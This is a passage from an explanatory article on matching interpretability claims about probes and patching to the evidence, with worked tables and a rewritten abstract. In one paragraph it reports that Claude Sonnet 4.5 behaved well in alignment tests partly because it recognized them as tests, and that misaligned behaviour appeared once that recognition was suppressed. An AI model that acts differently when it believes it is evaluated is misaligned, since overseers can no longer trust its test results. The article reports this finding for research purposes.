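|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Probes, correlations | is decodable from, predicts, correlates with | "Subject number is linearly decodable at layer 10." |
| Intervention | Patching, steering, ablation | changes, affects, is sufficient to shift | "Changing this direction shifts the preferred verb." |
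| Counterfactual | A rerun of one prompt | would have | "With the plural value, the model would have preferred 'are' here." |
| Counterfactual, with alternatives excluded | Tests of necessity and of other pathways | is necessary for, computes, controls, the mechanism | None of the experiments described so far |
| Unclear | | encodes, represents, stores | Define the verb or replace it |

It helps to make the probe the subject of the sentence. Joshi and colleagues praise the paper on Gemini's production probes for doing this. Its phrase "probes fail to generalise" describes what happened to the probes without implying anything about how Gemini works.

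A careful verb doesn't always stop readers from inferring causation. In *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, Gershman and Ullman (2023) showed American adults sentences about made-up substances, such as "Themaglin is associated with Pneuben". Even when participants could answer that neither substance caused the other, 47% chose a causal interpretation. When the sentence mentioned an increased risk, they typically concluded that the first substance caused the second.

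Trained readers may do the same. *Hedges, mottes, and baileys* (Alvarez-Vargas, Braithwaite and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 142 people, mostly academic psychologists, rated summaries of invented non-experimental studies. Compared with openly causal wording, statistical wording such as "predicts" raised the ratings for design and analysis by 0.34 to 0.80 standard deviations, but it didn't reduce support for policy recommendations that assumed a cause. When asked how many of the two summaries had used explicitly causal language, 79 participants answered wrongly, which makes the estimates less reliable. However, 53 of those 79 answered "both", so many of them may have read the statistical wording as causal.

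These experiments weren't about language models, but they suggest that researchers shouldn't rely on the word "decodable" to convey what a study left untested. They should state it in a separate sentence, such as "We did not test whether the model uses this information."

Claims can also change when other people cite them. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* compared diabetes guidelines with the research they cited. In 27.2% of the guidelines' statements, the causal wording was stronger than in the cited study or otherwise didn't match it.

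### Why "may encode" doesn't help

Adding "may" to a claim makes it less confident but doesn't change what it claims. "The model may encode subject number" is still about encoding, which the probe didn't test, and it was just as true before the study. It is better to state a weaker claim with confidence: "A linear probe can decode subject number from layer 10."

Joshi and colleagues therefore ignored hedges when they assigned a claim to a rung. This made little difference to their total, because they recorded an explicit hedge for only 3 of the 99 claims with a gap.

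*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* uses a seven-point scale that ranks "might increase cancer risk" as stronger than "linked to cancer risk" but weaker than "can increase cancer risk". However, a replication study with the same title reports that later work found readers don't consistently distinguish "might", "linked to" and "associated with". Choosing carefully among such phrases is therefore unlikely to make a probing result much clearer.

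The word "may" is useful when it refers to a specific uncertainty. In the running example, the subject is always the first noun, so the probe may have learned the first noun's number instead of the subject's. The researcher could test this with openings such as "Near the keys, the cabinet", where the subject comes second.

### Rewriting an abstract

Joshi and colleagues end with a checklist for matching claims to evidence. In slightly simplified form, it asks:

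1. What exactly did the study measure?
2. Which rung does the method reach?
3. Which rung does the claim need?
4. Is the method's rung at least as high as the claim's? If not, the researcher should strengthen the method or weaken the claim.
5. Which other explanations remain?
6. What did the researcher vary to test robustness?
7. What does the result apply to, and where does it stop?

The table applies the checklist to an invented abstract of the running example, using the invented figures from earlier sections.

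| First draft | Revision |
|---|---|
| Language models encode the grammatical number of the subject. | A linear probe can decode the subject's grammatical number from the activations of an English language model with one billion parameters. |
| Our probe is 91% accurate at layer 10, where the model computes number. | At layer 10, which we chose by cross-validation on the training nouns, the probe correctly labelled 91% of 400 test openings (95% interval: 86–96%). None of the 20 test subjects appeared in training. |
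| This is far above chance. | Averaged static word vectors scored 74%, averaged layer-0 vectors 75%, and 20 networks with randomized layers at most 77%. |
| The probe ignores distracting nouns. | Accuracy was 98% when the two nouns had the same number and 84% when they differed. |
| These results suggest that the model may use number to choose its verbs. | We did not test whether the model uses this information to choose verbs. |
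| *(no sentence on other explanations)* | The subject was the first noun in every opening, so the probe may have learned the first noun's number. |
| Our findings reveal how language models understand grammar. | The main result applies to one training run, the last token before the verb, and short openings such as "The key to the cabinet". On openings with a relative clause, the same probe scored 68%. |

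The first draft's claim about layer 10 is wrong because cross-validation found only the layer where the probe worked best. An earlier layer could have computed the number and left it in the residual stream. The fourth sentence is also wrong, because a probe unaffected by the other noun wouldn't do 14 points worse when the nouns differ.

If the researcher had also run the patching experiment, this sentence could replace the fifth: "Replacing the value along one direction with the value from a matched opening shifted the log-odds by 2.6 toward the other verb, compared with at most 0.2 for 99 random directions." It would make a second-rung claim, but the other sentences would still make first-rung claims despite the added intervention.

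The scope statement consists of the last row of the revision and the language and model size from the first row. It belongs in the abstract, because someone who reads only "language models encode number" has no reason to look for exceptions. The title should have the same scope. "Decoding subject number from a one-billion-parameter language model" is accurate, while "How language models represent grammar" is too broad for a study of one model and one construction. The scope statement should also include results that limit the claim, such as the 68%, as well as conditions that the study didn't test.

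### Stating the assumptions of a causal claim

A study that adds an intervention has to explain why the result supports its causal interpretation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026), another position paper, proposes rules for doing so. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for the evidence to establish the claimed cause. A large patching effect shows that the output changed, but it takes further assumptions to conclude that the patched component normally produces the behaviour.

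Lin and Liu propose that a paper should say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. The main text should number the assumptions behind the claim and give the evidence for each. It should also test the assumptions or say what would count against them, and explain how the conclusion would change if they failed. These requirements don't apply to papers that claim only an association. Lin and Liu borrow the proposal from economics, where researchers routinely state such assumptions.

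For the patch in the running example, the section on assumptions could be a short table.

| Assumption | Check | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| The direction carries subject number and little else that affects the verb. | Shift the nearest noun's direction; measure the loss on ordinary text. | Another property may cause the effect. |
| The patch doesn't activate a normally dormant pathway. | Use the difference between averages; copy values from real openings. | The patch shows what can change the verb, not what normally determines it. |
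| The log-odds of "are" over "is" measure agreement. | Repeat the test with "have" and "has". | The direction may favour the word "are" instead of plural verbs in general. |

Lin and Liu support their proposal with two audits. In the first, one person coded ten papers chosen to cover four kinds of method. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some. Five treated a measure such as the size of a patching effect as causal support without stating the assumptions behind it, and three more did so in part. In the second, two people coded 30 papers and again found no section on identification assumptions. Between 19 and 26 of these papers did the same with such measures, depending on how the coders' disagreements were resolved.

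The second audit is weak evidence about missing sections, because its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and would have missed a section in the main text. The coders also often disagreed about whether papers disclosed their assumptions (Cohen's $\kappa$ = 0.26). Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers don't state their assumptions clearly enough, but an unclear coding rule could produce the same disagreement. They don't present their counts as estimates for the whole field, and the proposal doesn't depend on those counts, since a reader needs to know a causal claim's assumptions however many papers leave them out.

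They discuss the objection that such sections could become boilerplate. The third column helps prevent this because it is hard to fill in without thinking about the particular experiment.

### The cost of too much caution

Researchers can also claim too little. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) gives reasons for caution when reporting how language systems fail. In probing, a low score can lead researchers to overstate what a model lacks. "The model doesn't represent tense" is a stronger claim than "a linear probe did not decode tense at these layers", because the information may be present in a nonlinear form.

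Too many hedges can also hide a solid result. If the 91% holds on new nouns and beats every baseline, "our results might tentatively suggest some sensitivity to number" understates the finding. The researcher should state the decodability result without hedging and hedge only the claims that are uncertain.

Careful wording made little difference to news coverage in a randomized trial of 312 press releases, reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019). The researchers suggested cautious claims for correlational studies and direct causal claims for experiments. In some releases, they also suggested a sentence about whether the study could establish a cause. News outlets covered 55% of the releases in which the researchers had set out to match the claims to the evidence, and 55% of the others. They covered 53% of releases with the extra sentence and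 56% without it. The trial could have missed a small effect, because many press releases in the comparison groups already matched their claims to the evidence.

Avoiding causal language altogether can also cause problems. Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues point out that researchers can present a study as merely predictive when it is interesting only because it implies a cause. Reviewers may then never ask for the evidence a causal claim would need. If researchers care about subject number because the model might use it to choose verbs, they should say so and report whether they tested it.

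### When usefulness matters more than mechanism

Some researchers think the field worries too much about mechanisms. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now works on practical safety problems and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that stand in for a larger goal.

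Its main example is from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had behaved perfectly in some alignment tests, partly because it recognized them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. They only partly understood how the model worked, but they still found a problem that the ordinary tests had missed. The post also warns that it is hard to verify that such a change comes from removing the recognition and not from a side effect of the intervention.

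Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it depends on something that still matters outside the task. Otherwise, the method may fail on new data without warning. Gao similarly argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that someone who understands a fault in a program can often predict when it will break again, while someone who fixed it by changing settings at random cannot. One commenter on Gao's post objects that no one could take in all the detail of a large model, so full understanding is unattainable.

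The two sides disagree less about small studies than this suggests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* accepts a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task, and the patching experiment tests one: if the model uses the direction for subject number, changing that direction should change the verb. But the post doesn't include very small models such as GPT-2 Small in its recommended settings, because their quirks may not generalize. It asks projects that use these models to make an especially convincing case for their goal and proxy task.

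On the pragmatic view, a researcher who builds a probe as a detector can drop the word "encodes" and report how well the probe detects its target. The claim still needs a baseline and a scope. "The probe detects harmful requests" is too broad if every test prompt came from one dataset. A claim with both a baseline and a scope would be "On English prompts from two new sources, the probe missed fewer harmful requests than a keyword filter at the same false-alarm rate." This can be correct even if nobody knows whether the model uses the information.
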